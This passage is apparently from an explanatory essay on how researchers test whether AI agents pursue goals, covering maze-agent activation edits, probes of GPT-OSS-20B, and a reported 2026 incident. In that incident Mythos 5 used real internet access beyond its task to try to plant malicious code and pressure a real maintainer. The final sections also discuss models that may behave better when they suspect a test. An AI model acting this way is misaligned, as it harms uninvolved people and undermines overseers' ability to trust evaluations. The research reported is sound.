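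*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports such an edit in a small network, one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse came to a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, so the mouse's choice depended partly on the layout.

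One of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. It helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese. This is hard to explain with a standard recovered reward. If the mouse were weighing a fixed reward for cheese against a fixed reward for the corner and planning the best route, only the number of steps should matter. The mouse seems instead to be drawn to cheese that looks close, even if there is a wall in the way.

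Mini and colleagues examined the activity about halfway through the network, where it produces 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose values were high wherever the cheese was.

They tested these channels by replacing their values with values from a different maze. If the channels guide the mouse by recording the cheese's location, the replacement should matter mainly when the cheese in the other maze is somewhere else. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was somewhere else, and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place. The 11 per cent figure is a control, because values from another maze could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to cheese.

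The researchers then set a single value in one channel to +5.5, at the point corresponding to a chosen part of the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. The causal reading of a goal requires this kind of evidence, which shows that the network contains a record of where the cheese is and that changing the record changes where the mouse goes.

The edits only partly controlled the mouse. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The researchers measured control by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 across all targets when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese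 in ways the researchers hadn't found.

It is also unclear whether these edits change what the mouse wants or only where it "thinks" the cheese is. Mini and colleagues measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was in the maze. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. But the subtraction often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese, and adding the difference didn't make the mouse more likely to go for it. Both results make more sense if the edit affects perception. That doesn't undermine the claim that the mouse pursues cheese, since an agent pursuing cheese should respond to false information about its location. But an edit to the mouse's preferences would have to change how it chooses between cheese and the corner when it knows where both are.

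### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tried to combine behavioural and internal evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave it a grid written as text, with the whole layout visible, and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time.

All the model's moves were optimal in grids without internal walls, compared with 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as preferring to move right.

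The researchers then added a key. In the first grid, the model needed it to open a door on the way to the goal. The other two grids had no door, so the key was useless there.

| Grid | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| No door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, one with the key | 67.3% | 71.4% |

In the grid with a door, we can't tell whether the model values the key for itself or only as a means to the goal. Removing the door separates the two explanations. The model then left the key alone in 83 per cent of runs, so it mostly treated the key as a means. But 75 per cent of its bad moves were towards the key.

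The grid with two paths is a more sensitive test because the model can take the key without a detour, so even a weak preference can decide between two equally good routes. The 67.3 per cent looks like such a preference, though 50 per cent isn't necessarily the right comparison, since the model might favour one of the paths anyway. A better comparison is how often it took the same path in a matching grid without the key. The researchers ran such a grid, and the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by 66 per cent on average, so the key probably affected the route.

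Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The model may instead have misread the instructions. The prompt described doors even when the grid had none, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, so the model might have collected the key because it took the key to be necessary. We could test this by removing the passage about doors, or by stating plainly in the prompt that the key does nothing.

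### What probes found

The model may make a bad move because it is no longer pursuing the goal or because it represents the grid incorrectly. To investigate, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activity from just before it began to reason. Given that activity and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

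A small neural network used as a probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It did best on 11 × 11 grids, where it was right 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler linear probe. The decoded maps usually marked the right squares as the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring squares and were poor at showing walls. Even in 15 × 15 grids, the most probable positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

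The researchers then asked whether the model's moves made sense on its decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were bad in the real grid were optimal on the map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures were due to a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs a stronger baseline. In a fairly open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even an inaccurate map would make many bad moves look sensible. This is less likely in a maze, where there is usually only one good move. Consistent with this, the map accounted for 88.4 per cent of bad moves in the grids with the fewest internal walls but only 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like ones. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87 against 82.5 per cent, averaged over grid sizes). If the decoded map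 accurately recorded what the model believed, we would expect it to predict the moves better than the real grid.

Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their choice of a single position for the agent and the goal, which ignores the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the map predicted the moves better than the real grid did. But each extra position can only add to the moves that count as optimal, so the fit would improve even if the extra positions were wrong. Allowing the same number of randomly chosen nearby positions would show how much of the improvement comes simply from counting more moves as optimal.

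Other probes tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once. The best one identified the first move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but paths often continue in the same direction for several steps, so a probe that identified the first move could beat random guessing on the next few without detecting a plan. A probe trained on a randomised copy of the model, as in the tests on BERT, would be a harder baseline to beat.

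### Why decoding a goal doesn't show that the model uses it

Even a perfect probe would show only that the model's activity contains information about the goal's position, as with sentiment in BERT. The prompt includes the grid, so the activity is likely to contain some trace of that position.

An intervention tests whether the information affects what the agent does. We change the information inside the network, try to leave everything else as it was, and see whether the agent's actions change to match. Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching. They took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and that called for different moves. They then copied internal activity from the run on one grid into the run on the other.

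Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. These covered an early, a middle and a late layer, at several points in the text, including the points where the probes had read the map. Copying the activity of every layer at once did change the move when it was done at the symbols describing the grid or just before the model answered. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the copying didn't simply break the model.

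The model may still use its map despite the failures, because the information may be spread over many layers, with the rest of the network making up for a change to one of them. The successes are also weak evidence about the map. Replacing every layer's activity at the grid symbols is close to giving the model a different input grid, and replacing it just before the answer may only transfer a decision that the model has already computed.

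The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is weaker than the evidence for the mouse. In both cases, a researcher can read off roughly where the goal is. But Mini and colleagues also showed that changing a particular record of the goal's position changes where the mouse goes, while Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established such a causal link for GPT-OSS-20B.

### Replaying a security incident

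Researchers can also test an explanation by changing what an agent has been told, without editing its internal activity. AISI did this after an incident in July 2026 that occurred during its tests of the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's language model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who was not involved in the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

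The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. It might have been willing to leave real people alone but mistakenly believed that these people weren't real. Or it might have continued even if the evidence had shown that they were real. The record fits both explanations. Similarly, an agent that keeps walking right after the coin has moved may not know that the coin is elsewhere.

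Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue the task, with simulated responses and no internet access, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

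With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. This greatly weakens the explanation that it would have stopped if it had known the facts. When the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It stopped in the other 22, so it was able to read the summary and act on it, and it wasn't determined to attack regardless of instructions.

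Lack of ability is also an unlikely explanation. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. It gave more bad reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, and all the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If confusion alone had caused these errors, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. This argument is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the maintainer was real, and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion.

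Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
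| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The behaviour occurred in more than one run and more than one model. The last two rows show why a count of attacks isn't enough to attribute a goal. Neither model attempted delivery, but if their stated reasons are accurate, making the attack easier might change GPT-5.5's behaviour and shouldn't change Opus 5.5's.

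Järviniemi and colleagues were left with two explanations. They think it likely that Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, in which a pull towards finishing the task biased its conclusions about what was acceptable. They also think its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Both could be true. The replay doesn't distinguish between them, and doing so would require information about how Anthropic trained the model.

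The edited summaries show directly that certain information did not change what the model did. The evidence about why it acted is weaker, because it comes from the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. Answers to direct questions are especially hard to interpret, because a model might recognise the harm when asked but never consider it while working. In the replays, the models' reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model.

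The replays also took place in a simulation, so a model that suspected this would have been right. This is a serious problem for GPT-6 Astra, which said in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the replay of the original incident. Mythos 5 said this in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, and it described the internet services it was using as real more often than as simulated.

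The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may care more about staying within the task, or they may behave better when they think someone is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell which, and to find out they would need scenarios that the models didn't recognise as tests, not more runs of the same ones.
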